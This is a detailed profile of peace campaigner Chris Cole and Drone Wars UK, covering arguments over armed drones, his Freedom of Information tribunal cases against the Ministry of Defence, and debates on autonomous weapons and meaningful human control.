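# Chris Cole of Drone Wars UK on armed drones and AI in weapons

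## Cole's case against armed drones, from 2010

Chris Cole is a British peace campaigner who founded Drone Wars UK in 2010 and still directs it. The small organisation researches how armed forces use drones, publishes its findings and campaigns against the use of drones in war. It also increasingly covers artificial intelligence in weapons.

An armed drone is an aircraft that carries weapons but no crew. People on the ground fly it by remote control, sometimes from another continent, and decide when it fires. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without a person approving each attack. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots". They want governments to adopt a standard of "meaningful human control", under which a person must understand the weapon, know the situation and be able to decide on each use of force. Cole began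 with remotely flown aircraft, though by 2012 he was already worried about how much autonomy their successors would have.

Cole came to the subject through the peace movement. According to TruePublica's contributor profile, *Chris Cole* (2016), he is a former director of the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a Christian pacifist body, and former co-ordinator of Campaign Against Arms Trade, and has been to prison several times for nonviolent direct action against war. Drone Wars UK started as a blog on 1 June 2010, Cole recalled in an essay for its tenth anniversary (Drone Wars UK, 2020). That September, the Fellowship published *Convenient Killing: Armed Drones and the Playstation Mentality*, which he co-wrote. He works at Drone Wars UK full-time and two colleagues work three days a week, according to its page *The Drone Wars Team*; one of them, Peter Burt, covers artificial intelligence and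 autonomy. Cole has also submitted evidence to the parliamentary committees on defence, human rights and arms exports.

For most of this period Britain's armed drone was the Reaper, made by the American company General Atomics. Cole (2012) gives its early history in *Drone Wars Briefing*. The UK signed a deal for its first three in October 2006, began flying them over Afghanistan a year later and fired from one for the first time in June 2008. A Reaper can stay up for around 18 hours, normally at about 25,000 feet, with up to four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound laser-guided bombs. The aircraft were based at Kandahar, and their crews controlled them by satellite from an air base in Nevada. By September 2011 the Reapers had carried out 200 strikes. Later posts in Drone Wars UK's *Index* cover Reaper strikes in Iraq from November 2014 and a deployment to Sudan in 2023, and in July 2025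 the organisation was still reporting British drone strikes on ISIS.

### Taking away the cost of war

Cole told VICE in 2013 that his main objection to armed drones was that they "make war more likely". He argued that politicians lose support for a war when television shows coffins coming home. Because drones keep soldiers out of danger, he said, they remove that political risk, and a leader who might have put up with slow, messy diplomacy will find the "clean solution" easier to choose. Drone Wars UK (2014) made the same argument and added that such quick fixes draw governments away from the long work of dealing with a conflict's causes.

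Ministry of Defence (MoD) staff had the same worry. In a doctrine note of March 2011, which Cole quotes in the *Briefing*, they wrote that risk to one's own forces helps to restrain aggressive policy, and that Britain might "make war more likely" by keeping the horror of war at a distance. They also wrote that saving aircrew lives was morally justified in itself and must temper this concern. Cole reports both points, but his conclusion repeats only the concern that war might become more likely.

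His argument covers both a government's decision to enter a conflict and a crew's decision to open fire once there, and he sometimes conflates the two. On the decision to fire, he told VICE that he thought piloted aircraft mostly hit targets planned in advance, so a high share of unplanned strikes by drones would suggest that their crews were firing more readily. The MoD refused to release the numbers. The test looks doubtful anyway, because a June 2016 headline in the organisation's index puts the share of pre-planned British air strikes in Iraq and Syria at only 5 per cent. If that figure includes the RAF's Tornados and Typhoons, as the wording suggests, piloted aircraft were mostly hitting unplanned targets too.

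Cole's early evidence that drones make it easier to enter conflicts was the number of places under attack. He told Woods and Slater (2011), of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, that the United States had used drones in six countries that year, and that many military experts thought this would have been impossible without them. The count is a little loose, because the *Briefing* two months later listed drone strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia, Libya and Gaza, and the drones over Gaza were Israeli. NATO was also flying many piloted aircraft in Afghanistan and Libya. Cole's point is strongest for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, since the United States was not at war with any of them.

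Targeted killing, the deliberate killing of chosen individuals, also spread in those three countries. The CIA carried out nine drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2007 and 118 in 2010. Cole expected other states to follow the example and "assassinate people they simply designate as terrorists". In 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a Cardiff-born member of ISIS, in Syria, where Parliament had not yet authorised British strikes.

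Cole rejects the phrase "risk-free war", which he attributes to the drone industry. He told The Canary that using drones "transfers the cost of war from soldiers to civilians". He blames much of this on what the military calls persistent presence. A drone can circle over a town for days while its crew looks for suspicious behaviour, and people below cannot know what the crew will consider suspicious. He also expects some of the danger to come back, and in 2011 he pointed to the backlash in Pakistan.

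Air Marshal Greg Bagwell, a former RAF Deputy Commander Operations, partly agreed with him about that. In *Interview of Air Marshall Greg Bagwell*, published in January 2018, Cole asked him about a campaign in which the RAF had killed some 3,000 ISIS fighters without losing anyone to enemy action. Bagwell replied that an enemy facing such an advantage looks for a way round it, "and that is what terrorism is".

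### The dispute over precision

Cole thinks the public accepts drone strikes largely because people believe they kill only terrorists. In the blog post *Death of a Civilian* (2018), he writes that this belief creates "public permission for the expansion of air campaigns". The word "precision" contributes to the belief. The post quotes Lieutenant Colonel Jill Long of the US Air Force, who warned that most civilians take the word to mean accuracy, whereas the military uses it to refer to a discriminate targeting process, without implying accuracy.

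The *Briefing* compares official claims with reported deaths. In June 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counter-terrorism adviser, said that American operations in Pakistan had not caused a single collateral death for a year. But in March 2011 a drone strike on a tribal gathering about mineral rights had killed at least forty people, reportedly including children. For the period since 2004, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found credible reports of at least 392 civilians among at least 2,347 dead, or about one in six. Other estimates of the civilian share ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, so the true figure was very uncertain. In July 2011 the MoD confirmed that a British Reaper had mistakenly killed four Afghan civilians and injured two others.

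Cole also doubts that crews see as well as officials suggest. He cites the father of one of two American servicemen whom a US drone killed by mistake in April 2011. The father watched the drone's video and saw "three blobs in really dark shadows", with no visible uniforms or weapons.

Cole is more careful about the crews' state of mind than the title of *Convenient Killing* suggests. Philip Alston, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, had warned of a "PlayStation mentality", the idea that physical distance makes killing easier. Cole told VICE that the evidence was mixed. Some reports described pilots who were deeply engaged with what they watched and suffered for it. But he also cited a 2010 US attack that killed 23 civilians, after which investigators found that the drone crew had been too inclined to attack. He said this was only one piece of evidence and that more research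 was needed.

The dispute in Britain became most intense over the war against ISIS. By late 2017 the RAF had carried out more than 1,600 strikes in Iraq and Syria, and the MoD maintained that it had no evidence of civilian deaths. Cole told Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, that this claim was "simply not credible". Bagwell called it "almost unbelievable", but insisted that the MoD did its utmost to avoid such deaths. Bagwell also worried that the public was coming to think of war as bloodless. In May 2018, according to a headline in Drone Wars UK's index, the MoD admitted that a British drone strike had killed a civilian in Syria.

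Cole was right about the perfect record. It is harder to tell whether drones kill more civilians than piloted aircraft would in the same place. The 2018 admission does not help answer that, because the MoD's claim had covered both kinds of aircraft. The anniversary essay does not settle it either. Cole answers most of his questions there with lists of newspaper headlines, and only one headline compares the two. It comes from *The Guardian* and reports an adviser's finding that US drone strikes were deadlier to Afghan civilians than strikes by manned aircraft.

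### Do drones lower the threshold for force?

In a February 2016 TruePublica article, *Drones ‘lower threshold of lethal force’ academic study finds* (2016), Cole described an attempt to test his main claim. The study, *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015), was by two political scientists and was published by the US Army War College's press. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans through an online labour market and gave each person one of twelve mock news stories about a planned US military action in Yemen. The stories varied the means (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and the purpose (to fight terrorists, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, stop mass killings or save a government from violent overthrow). About 300 people read each version and rated their support on a four-point scale from strong disapproval to strong approval.

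Readers favoured drones over ground troops whatever the purpose, and over piloted aircraft in every case except stopping mass killings. The differences were small. The average answer was just below "somewhat approve" for drones and shifted towards "somewhat disapprove" for the other means, and a reader's sex made about as much difference as the choice of a drone. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that critics were right to raise the risk but had overstated it. They thought drones might tip opinion where the public was almost evenly split, but doubted that drones would have much effect on how often wars happen.

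Even the small effect may have another cause. A government tends to choose drones where soldiers on the ground would be in particular danger, so readers told which weapon it chose may also be guessing at the kind of conflict. To address this, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the design in three new experiments and told readers that the weather had decided between drones and ground troops. Support no longer differed between the two. Since Walsh was one of the two original researchers, this seriously weakens the earlier result, at least as evidence that sparing soldiers in itself wins support.

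Cole wrote his article four years before that replication, but he already had reservations about the experiment. He wrote that it was unrealistic and did not offer the option of using no force. He thought the real issue was whether drones lead governments to use force where they would otherwise have used none, and he asked whether the United States would have struck so often inside Pakistan without them. No survey can answer that question, and both studies measured what members of the American public think of a proposed attack. As Walsh and Schulzke point out, elected officials make the decision and may ignore public opinion.

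The reasoning of officials and officers is better evidence of what states do, and some of it supports Cole. *Future Operating Environment 2035*, an MoD paper quoted in his article, predicted that remote and automated systems would reduce casualties and so "potentially change the threshold for the use of force". General Stanley McChrystal, who had commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, made a similar point at a conference in London. These are informed opinions about how such systems could affect decisions to use force, and they come from people with no reason to help a peace campaigner, but they don't show whether wars have become more common.

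One British episode comes closer to a test. In September 2014 Parliament approved strikes on ISIS in Iraq only, and it did not extend that approval to Syria until December 2015. In between, the RAF flew armed Reapers over Syria. Cole suggested to Bagwell that Britain had crossed the border with drones because nobody wanted to risk armed aircraft with crews on board. Bagwell answered that Parliament had restricted strikes, not flights, that the MoD had authorised the missions, and that piloted surveillance aircraft also flew over Syria. If so, Britain did not need drones to cross the border. But Bagwell also said it was militarily difficult to send the "most vulnerable aeroplanes" into the more dangerous areas. A commander can accept that danger more easily when nobody is on board.

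### Replies to the case, and Cole's answers

Many officers say that a drone is just another military aircraft and that critics are fixated on it. Some have been dismissive of those critics. *RPAS*, a paper in an RAF journal, states that it aims to dispel myths spread by "the uninformed". Bagwell was more courteous. He told Cole that drones had become "totemic" and that people who objected to kill lists should argue about kill lists, since the military could just as easily use other tools. He then corrected himself, saying "not just as easily", and explained that watching a compound for 24 hours with a weapon to hand calls for an aircraft that can stay there, while a piloted jet has to keep handing over to another.

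Cole seized on the correction, with some justification, because his case rests on what drones make easy. His other example was a 2006 incident from the memoir of Matt Martin, an American drone pilot. A British pilot flying a US Predator hesitated over a strike, apparently because of British rules of engagement, so Martin had an American crew take over, and they killed four people. Bagwell said that with piloted aircraft a coalition would simply send another plane, and that the principle was the same, but he accepted that a pilot can't be replaced in mid-flight. In the anniversary essay, Cole conceded that everyone who had urged him to look beyond drones "had a good point", but argued that close scrutiny of one weapon helps the public to debate modern warfare in general.

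Others argue that the problem is policy, and that a government that decides to kill suspects far from any battlefield is at fault whatever weapon it uses. In *The danger of drones*, Drone Wars UK replies that it is hard to imagine targeted killing expanding so far without the technology. That is probably true, but Cole's own figures for Pakistan also suggest that the pace of the strikes was a political choice, which supports his critics. The CIA had armed Predators throughout the years in which it carried out nine strikes, and of the 300 strikes that the Bureau had counted by October 2011, 248 took place under President Obama.

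In practice the organisation also argues about policy. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on targeted killing in May 2016. Drone Wars UK (2016) disagreed with some of the report's general conclusions but backed its calls for the government to explain on what grounds it would apply the law of war outside an armed conflict, what it meant by an "imminent" threat, and what legal basis it had for helping with American strikes.

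Cole has most trouble answering the argument that long surveillance spares civilians. A crew that can watch for hours can wait until a street is empty, and in November 2011 the RAF reported that a Reaper crew had called off attacks when civilians were at risk. The House of Commons Defence Committee also saw value in the aircraft after an inquiry into what it called remotely piloted air systems. According to UK Parliament's *Remotely piloted aircraft are key military capability for future* (2014), the committee found that the intelligence they provide had "undoubtedly saved lives and prevented casualties", though it was referring to troops on the ground. It attributed the public controversy mainly to misunderstanding or a lack of information. In *Remotely piloted aircraft report*, Armed Forces Minister Mark Francois welcomed the committee's recognition that British operations "comply fully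 with international law".

Cole answers that the same hours overhead also give a crew time to look for targets, and that commanders who trust their cameras may approve strikes they would once have thought too dangerous for civilians. He poses the second point as a question in the *Briefing* because he had no data to settle it.

The committee also lacked data, though it did press the MoD for an updated version of the 2011 doctrine note by September 2014 and for "absolute clarity" on whether Americans had flown British Reapers on more than take-offs and landings. It also urged the ministry to continue its "public awareness programme", on which Drone Wars UK (2014) commented, "PR it seems trumps transparency". openDemocracy carried a similar complaint that MPs had readily adopted the ministry's vocabulary. Cole had told VICE the year before that the committee saw itself as on the MoD's side.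 Drone Wars UK made a more substantial criticism in March, and repeated it in *PR Trumps Transparency Part II* after the government's reply in July, that the MPs had assessed the use of drones without details of what British drones had done in Afghanistan or any analysis of their effect on the ground. The MoD held the strike records, and without them neither the committee nor Cole could show whether drone surveillance had saved Afghan civilians or led to their deaths.

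## Requests for official data and the tribunal cases, 2012 to 2024

Cole's main research method is to ask the MoD for figures it has not published. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone may request information that a public authority holds, and the authority must release it unless an exemption applies. Drone Wars UK has sent the ministry FoI requests since 2010. From 2015 to 2022 Cole received quarterly answers to much the same questions: how many missions the RAF's Reapers and piloted jets had flown each month, how many had entered Iraq and how many Syria, how often the aircraft had fired, and with what weapons. He published the answers as tables and compared them with the RAF's announcements.

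In 2012 The Independent reported that the RAF had described 98 drone strikes in Afghanistan since 2008, while figures Cole had obtained showed at least 266 missile launches. The newspaper concluded that 60 per cent of attacks went unreported. That figure may be a little high, since a crew can fire more than one missile in a strike. But in the first months over Iraq, Reapers fired 102 missiles on 87 occasions, and at that rate more than half of the Afghan strikes would still have gone unreported.

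### What the figures showed

The Iraq figures come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Revealed* (2015), which used Cole's data. The MoD described the Reaper as mainly an intelligence aircraft. This was accurate, since Reapers flew 301 missions between September 2014 and March 2015 and their crews fired no missile on at least 214 of them. But the description gave little idea of how much of the bombing drones were doing. Tornado jets carried out 115 strikes in Iraq in the same period, and Reapers carried out about 43 per cent of the two types' combined total.

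In June 2022 Cole (2022) published a searchable list of all known British strikes on ISIS, which Drone Wars UK later extended to December 2023. He compiled it from more than 1,650 official reports, according to his post *Unreported drone strikes revealed*. More than 40 of these reports were missing from the MoD's own online list, including the first four of the campaign. He also found eight Reaper strikes from late 2018 for which the MoD had released no details at the time, and suggested that several might have been targeted killings. One report may describe several strikes, and the MoD had already counted 1,925 strikes by the end of 2018, according to Drone Wars UK's *Latest FoI release from MoD* (2019).

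The quarterly statistics exposed other gaps. Drone Wars UK's *Overview of UK air strikes in Iraq and Syria* (2021) describes several strikes that the MoD had not announced, including one on a person riding a motorcycle in Syria. Cole later told a tribunal that the MoD had confirmed that it had left strikes out by mistake.

Drone Wars UK's *Accidents Will Happen* (2019) lists 254 crashes of large military drones from 2009 to 2018, or about two a month. American operators lost 178 of the aircraft and British operators 14. The sources are official investigations, FoI responses and press reports, so countries that publish little will look safer than they are. Drone Wars UK used the total to argue against letting large drones fly in civilian airspace. But that argument needs a crash rate, and without the hours flown, the total cannot show whether drones crash more often than piloted aircraft.

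The biggest gap concerns the people killed. On 4 April 2018 the MoD announced that a Reaper had destroyed a vehicle and its occupants in Syria on 26 March. A month later the Defence Secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Parliament that a civilian on a motorcycle had entered the area at the last moment and died. Drone Wars UK's *UK drone strike kills civilian in Syria admits MoD* (2018) presents the two statements together. Airwars noted that the admission came a day after the BBC had quoted a coalition source who thought British strikes had probably killed civilians "on several occasions". Cole's statistics had not revealed the death, and the strike would have looked the same in them whether or not a civilian had died.

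Claire Wilmot, in the *London Review of Books*, gives the British record as more than 4,300 bombs, more than 4,000 ISIS fighters killed and one civilian killed. The United States admits that the coalition as a whole killed at least 1,437 civilians. Cole's data can help check the number of bombs, but not either of the British death tolls.

According to *Kafka in droneland* (Carlyle, 2013), the MoD refused to tell Cole whether everyone killed by British drones had been taking a direct part in hostilities. In 2023 he asked about local reports of civilian casualties from a Reaper strike at Al Bab in Syria. The ministry eventually replied that an investigation had confirmed there were none, but would not say whether the RAF had carried it out. Airwars has brought its own tribunal case over how Britain decides whether those killed were fighters or civilians.

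### From refusal to tribunal

If the MoD refuses a request, the requester first asks it to review its decision and then complains to the Information Commissioner, who regulates compliance with the Act. The Commissioner can examine the withheld information and issues a decision notice. The requester can appeal against the notice to the First-tier Tribunal, where a panel of three decides the matter afresh. A further appeal to the Upper Tribunal needs permission and must concern a point of law. In Cole's cases, the panels heard some of the evidence in closed session without Cole, then gave him a summary of what they could disclose.

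The MoD relied mainly on section 26 of the Act, the defence exemption. It covers information whose release "would, or would be likely to, prejudice" the capability, effectiveness or security of British forces or forces working with them. "Likely" here means a significant and weighty chance, which can be below 50 per cent. Section 27 similarly protects relations with other states and British interests abroad.

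Neither exemption is absolute, so even where one applies, the panel must order disclosure unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. In principle, Cole wins if the two are equal. But panels give "appropriate weight" to the ministry's predictions of harm because its officers have more information and experience. Once a panel accepts that disclosure would put soldiers' lives at risk, a requester has very little chance of winning.

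### Afghan strikes, 2012 to 2014

In January 2012 Cole asked the MoD for the date and province of every weapon launch by a British Reaper in Afghanistan. In May he asked how many launches came under the daily tasking orders, which commanders issue before take-off, and how many under "dynamic" procedures, which respond to events. He wanted the second set to test whether drone crews fire more readily. The MoD gave him yearly totals, which rose from 44 weapons in 2009 to 104 in 2012, and refused the rest.

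Cole argued that identifying the province would not help the Taliban because the area was too large. He also pointed out that British drones accounted for only about 2 per cent of the weapons fired from the air in 2011, and that RAF press releases sometimes gave more precise locations. The MoD's witness, a squadron leader who had flown Reapers, testified that the enemy adapted its tactics to what it learned. He said the RAF drafted its releases carefully to reveal little. He gave specific examples of the harm only in closed session.

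The First-tier Tribunal (2013) believed him and dismissed both appeals that October. The panel considered whether the MoD could release monthly or annual totals by province instead, and decided that this would be just as dangerous. It accepted a "significant public interest" in transparency about armed drones but held that these figures would not inform the legal or moral debate. The Commissioner had also sided with the MoD, but thought the figures would give a clear insight into how British forces used drones. On the tasking figures, the panel reasoned that crews apply the same rules to planned and unplanned strikes. This misses Cole's point, because he wanted to know how often crews fire, and they could fire more often without breaking any rule.

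Cole's lawyers sought permission to appeal, and Judge Nicholas Wikeley refused it in the Upper Tribunal's *CC v (1) The Information Commissioner, (2) The Ministry of Defence* (2014). He called the legality of armed drones one of the "most important and pressing issues" in international relations and law, but saw no realistic prospect of the appeal succeeding. Cole's side had complained that the panel did not explain how the enemy might adapt. Wikeley answered that any such explanation would reveal what the exemption was meant to protect.

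In 2015, after the Afghan mission had ended, the MoD named 16 provinces where its Reapers had fired but did not say how often. In *Finally revealed* (2015), Drone Wars UK wrote that it had expected strikes mainly or only in Helmand, where British troops were based, because ministers had described the Reaper as protection for forces on the ground. The panel had already explained that the aircraft served the whole coalition, so strikes elsewhere were not improper. But the spread of strikes surprised people who followed the subject closely, which suggests the panel had undervalued the information.

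The timing fits the MoD's claim that releasing such details during the fighting was dangerous. That claim fits less well with the ministry's release of the 5 per cent figure for pre-planned strikes in June 2016, during the war against ISIS. The figure was similar to information the ministry had said would endanger lives in Afghanistan, though it revealed less about Reapers if it also covered piloted aircraft.

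### The number and location of Reapers, 2016 to 2017

In March 2016 Cole asked the MoD how many Reapers were operating against ISIS that day and from which bases. The MoD had already disclosed that ten Tornados and six Typhoons were at Akrotiri in Cyprus, and during the Afghan war it had published the number of Reapers there. The MoD's witness, Group Captain Mark Flewin, called the figures for jets "generic" and said Cole wanted specific ones. He also said ISIS was more sophisticated than the Taliban and better able to piece information together. On section 27, he said Britain depended on the United States for its Reapers and knew what information the Americans were comfortable with it releasing.

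The First-tier Tribunal dismissed the appeal in August 2017. It compared the request to asking, during the Second World War, how many Lancaster bombers were available on a particular night. It also reasoned that if Britain had only one Reaper in operation and two drone strikes took place far apart at almost the same time, ISIS could work out that another country had carried out one of them. Cole had suggested that some Reapers might be in storage for lack of personnel, which he thought the public should know. The panel counted this against his appeal because ISIS could exploit the same fact.

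Drone Wars UK responded to the ruling by calling the distinction between generic and specific figures "doublespeak". The criticism has some force, because an enemy who knows the number of jets at a named base also has a fair idea of how many are available. Flewin said that Reapers raised particular sensitivities, but he could not explain them in open session.

Cole did win two of the arguments. The panel found a "respectable case" that drones may lower the threshold for military action. It was also not satisfied that the risk to relations with the United States was grave enough to justify withholding the number of Reapers under section 27. This did not help him get the number, because section 26 still covered it.

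### Flights outside the campaign against ISIS, 2020 to 2023

In January 2020 Cole added a question to his quarterly list for the MoD, asking how many sorties Reapers had flown in 2019 outside Operation Shader, the British campaign against ISIS, and where. The MoD answered his other questions but refused to answer this one. He later suggested that a range of numbers and a broad region would be enough. Clive Lewis MP gave evidence that ministers had refused to answer similar questions in Parliament, saying they did not comment on intelligence matters.

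The MoD's case for secrecy was stronger here than in the earlier appeals. Group Captain James Beldon described a "mosaic effect", in which an adversary combines harmless-looking pieces of information with what it already knows. Reapers often support wider operations, so evidence of their flights could reveal that British personnel were nearby. An adversary might also retaliate against the country hosting the aircraft. The panel also accepted that ambiguity can prevent a confrontation, which is a serious reply to Cole because his main concern is to make war less likely. A government that suspects British drones are active can choose to ignore them, but it may feel bound to respond once Britain confirms the flights.

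The First-tier Tribunal (2023) dismissed the appeal in May 2023, almost fifteen months after the hearing. It called the public interest in scrutiny "substantial" but held that the number of flights alone would reveal nothing about their purpose or legality. In *Tribunal upholds MoD refusal to disclose details of UK Reaper drone missions*, Drone Wars UK called this "sleight of hand" and argued that Parliament can scrutinise a deployment only once the government acknowledges it. This is a good answer on the value of the information, but it does not address the argument about danger.

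The case does not prove that there were secret missions. Drone Wars UK had run a headline in March 2020 stating that Reapers were flying outside the campaign, but the panel warned readers to infer nothing about the number of such flights, which could be zero. The Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, had told Lewis that Reapers were not carrying out strikes outside the theatres Parliament had approved.

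### The end of routine statistics, 2023 to 2024

Also in January 2023, while waiting for that ruling, Cole sent his usual questions about the previous three months. The MoD gave only the total missions and hours flown. It withheld the number of strikes, the weapons used and the split between Iraq and Syria, all of which it had released for the quarter before.

Besides section 26, the ministry now relied on section 23 or section 24, without saying which. Section 23 covers information from or about the intelligence agencies and special forces, and involves no public interest test. Section 24 covers national security and requires that test. The law allows an authority to cite the two as alternatives so that nobody can tell whether the agencies or special forces are involved. The Commissioner upheld the refusal in October 2023 and could not say which section applied. In *MoD abruptly ends responding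 to FoI requests on UK drone operations* (2023), Drone Wars UK speculated that security bodies might now be directing more of the drone operations, but it had no direct evidence.

At the hearing in September 2024, Group Captain Redican argued that the world had changed. Russia had invaded Ukraine, making war between states in Europe more likely, and Iran had become more powerful in the Middle East. Such states could combine far more data than ISIS could. The RAF was also carrying out far fewer strikes than in 2016, he said, so each one was less "hidden in the noise" and revealed more about tactics. Those tactics would remain in use after the Reaper retired, because its replacement, the Protector, would operate in much the same way. Redican accepted that the figures revealed little on their own, but said the MoD had to draw "a line in the sand" and should have done so earlier.

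Cole, who represented himself, asked how the same statistics could have become dangerous within three months. He had useful evidence in a letter from the MoD to the Commissioner, which Drone Wars UK quoted in its report of the hearing. The ministry had written that its past releases "cannot be directly linked to harm" to British forces in their current operations, but that they had revealed details of an aircraft that might one day face a more sophisticated enemy. Drone Wars UK later said the ministry had confirmed that no harm had ever occurred, which goes further than the letter.

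The First-tier Tribunal dismissed the appeal in *Cole v Information Commissioner* (2024) on 16 December. It held that the risks had grown gradually and that the MoD could probably have refused some earlier requests too. It did not require proof of past harm to support a prediction about future enemies. The panel also cited Cole's work as evidence for the mosaic effect, reasoning that if he could find gaps and inconsistencies by comparing the statistics over time, a hostile state could too.

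This panel valued the information more highly than the 2013 panel had. It accepted a "substantial public interest" in the use of drones for lethal strikes, and said this interest was just as strong even though most people would need an expert like Cole to interpret the numbers. It added that transparency was arguably more important at times of international tension. But it held that even a low risk to lives and national security outweighed the case for disclosure, and that the MoD's published strike statements and Parliament's committees provided some scrutiny. Neither fully replaces the statistics, because Cole had used them to find strikes missing from those statements, and a committee can question the ministry about secret figures only if it can see them.

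Cole does not seem to have appealed. The secrecy section of Drone Wars UK's index lists no later case, but this is weak evidence because it also omits the December ruling. On 10 June 2025 a British Reaper killed a man on a motorcycle in north-western Syria. The MoD described him as a known member of ISIS. Drone Wars UK's *The UK’s forgotten war* (2025) notes that the public knew of the strike only because the MoD had announced it. Without the quarterly figures, Cole can no longer check whether there were other strikes.

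## Autonomous weapons and the evidence to Parliament, 2018 to 2025

Cole called drones a "gateway technology" for autonomous weapons in an interview with The Real News, an American news outlet, soon after his tribunal case over the number of Reapers. He said autonomous weapons take the human out of the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Britain and the United States said they did not want such weapons. Cole thought that manufacturers, BAE Systems in particular, were developing them anyway because they did not believe governments would turn down the finished product. He agreed with them on that. In his view states find it very hard not to use a weapon once it exists, so campaigners had to stop autonomous weapons before they existed. He also thought that drones and autonomous weapons were both part of an effort to "rehabilitate war" with a public that had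 turned against it.

Cole's colleague Peter Burt developed the technical side of the argument in *Off the Leash* (2018), where he called remotely flown drones a "halfway house" to autonomous weapons. Engineers improve an armed drone's airframe, sensors, weapons, control software and communications link separately, so Burt expected autonomous drones to emerge from new combinations of existing technology, perhaps through a software upgrade. The Predator had already gone from a simple reconnaissance aircraft to a "hunter-killer" over thirty years. Computers can handle much of a drone's take-off, landing and navigation, but the crew still controls what Burt called the critical functions, which include recognising a target and firing at it.

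Burt also explained why a military might want to do without the crew. An enemy can jam or hack the link between pilot and aircraft, and a remotely flown drone that loses the link is useless. Computers react faster than people, and one operator could launch a very large number of autonomous drones. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, told a parliamentary group in October 2017 that a competent team could develop small armed autonomous drones and field them in large numbers within two years.

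The gateway argument is persuasive about a drone's ability to fire without permission, but choosing the right target is much harder. Burt acknowledged that machine learning needs many real examples and that militaries lack good data for targeting. He also doubted that even an advanced system could judge whether an attack was proportionate, as the laws of war require. Removing the approval step from an existing drone could therefore produce an autonomous weapon well before anyone could build one that complies with those laws. Burt gave the example of a weapon that kills everyone in an area where a commander believes there are only enemy fighters.

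In December 2022 General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, let an AI fly its large Avenger drone, avoid threats and chase a target together with a simulated second drone. Drone Wars UK's *New trials of AI-controlled drones show push towards ‘killer robots’* describes the trial as another building block towards autonomous weapons, but accepts that it would not lead directly to one.

### A definition that excluded almost everything

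*Off the Leash* mainly surveyed British research. Burt found dozens of relevant MoD-funded programmes, and The Independent picked out Taranis, an experimental BAE Systems drone that could fly itself, plot routes and locate targets. Taranis had cost more than £200 million. The MoD maintained that it had "no intention" of developing fully autonomous weapons.

Both could be true because of how the ministry defined autonomy. Burt used the Red Cross definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets by itself. The MoD required much more in its 2017 doctrine, reserving "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Christian Enemark pointed out in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that this would seem to cover only weapons controlled by some highly sophisticated future AI, whereas the broader definition covers some that already exist.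 Burt noted in *Lethal autonomous drones* (2019), a briefing for Scientists for Global Responsibility, that a House of Lords committee on AI had earlier called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments.

The MoD's assurance therefore ruled out very little. But Burt's evidence was about research that could contribute to autonomous weapons, and much of that research has other uses. The evidence did not show that the MoD had decided to build such a weapon.

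### Lessons from air defence

Militaries have used partly autonomous air defence systems for decades, and at least 89 states have them. In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system can detect a target and fire on it by itself, while the operator supervises and can abort the attack. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the political scientists Bode and Watts catalogued 28 of these systems and studied several disasters involving them. Drone Wars UK co-published the study, and Cole and Burt commented on drafts.

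The best-documented case is Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain had about four minutes to decide. During that time the ship's Aegis combat system automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The crew told the captain that the airliner was descending when it was climbing, and nobody senior checked. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis system. Its captain decided that the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane and held fire.

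Less is known about Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The launcher was probably operating without its usual command vehicle and radar, so its crew would have had little to help them tell an airliner from a military transport. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. Iranian officers said the crew had been warned of incoming cruise missiles, could not reach commanders and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. Bode and Watts also examined two incidents from the 2003 Iraq War in which American Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft.

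Bode and Watts blame the speed of the systems, the complexity of the tasks and the demands on the operators. As computers took over more of the work, operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it. They now have little to do until something goes wrong, and then have seconds to understand what the machine has done and decide whether it is mistaken. Bode and Watts set much the same conditions for meaningful control as the campaigners, but stress that operators must know where the system is weak and be able to question its choice of target. They add that decades of use have led states to accept a smaller human role without openly agreeing to it.

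Bode and Watts argue that "human error" is too simple a verdict on the Vincennes when the design of the system made the error likely, and the changed track number supports them. An advocate of automation could draw the opposite lesson, since Aegis displayed the airliner as climbing and people misread it. The Buk case is weaker evidence, because nobody outside knows how much of the engagement was automatic. The study starts from failures, so it can't show how often supervision works, but it does show that someone with the authority to stop an attack can be unable to use it.

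### Burt's evidence to the Lords

In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems, which the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones had proposed. Drone Wars UK's submission, *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, is dated April 2023, and only Burt signed it. Cole does not seem to have given evidence himself. He was not among the 13 witnesses at the first four hearings, which Drone Wars UK covered in posts including *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee*.

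Burt asked for a ban on weapons that target people, such as armed sentry robots, and on weapons that people cannot effectively control because nobody can explain how they work, they set their own goals or they act too fast. He included any weapon that uses machine learning to build its target profiles, the descriptions of what it may attack. This would rule out many weapons, since machine learning is the usual way to teach a computer to recognise objects in images. Other systems, such as air defences, would remain legal, but states, manufacturers and commanders would have a duty to keep them under meaningful human control.

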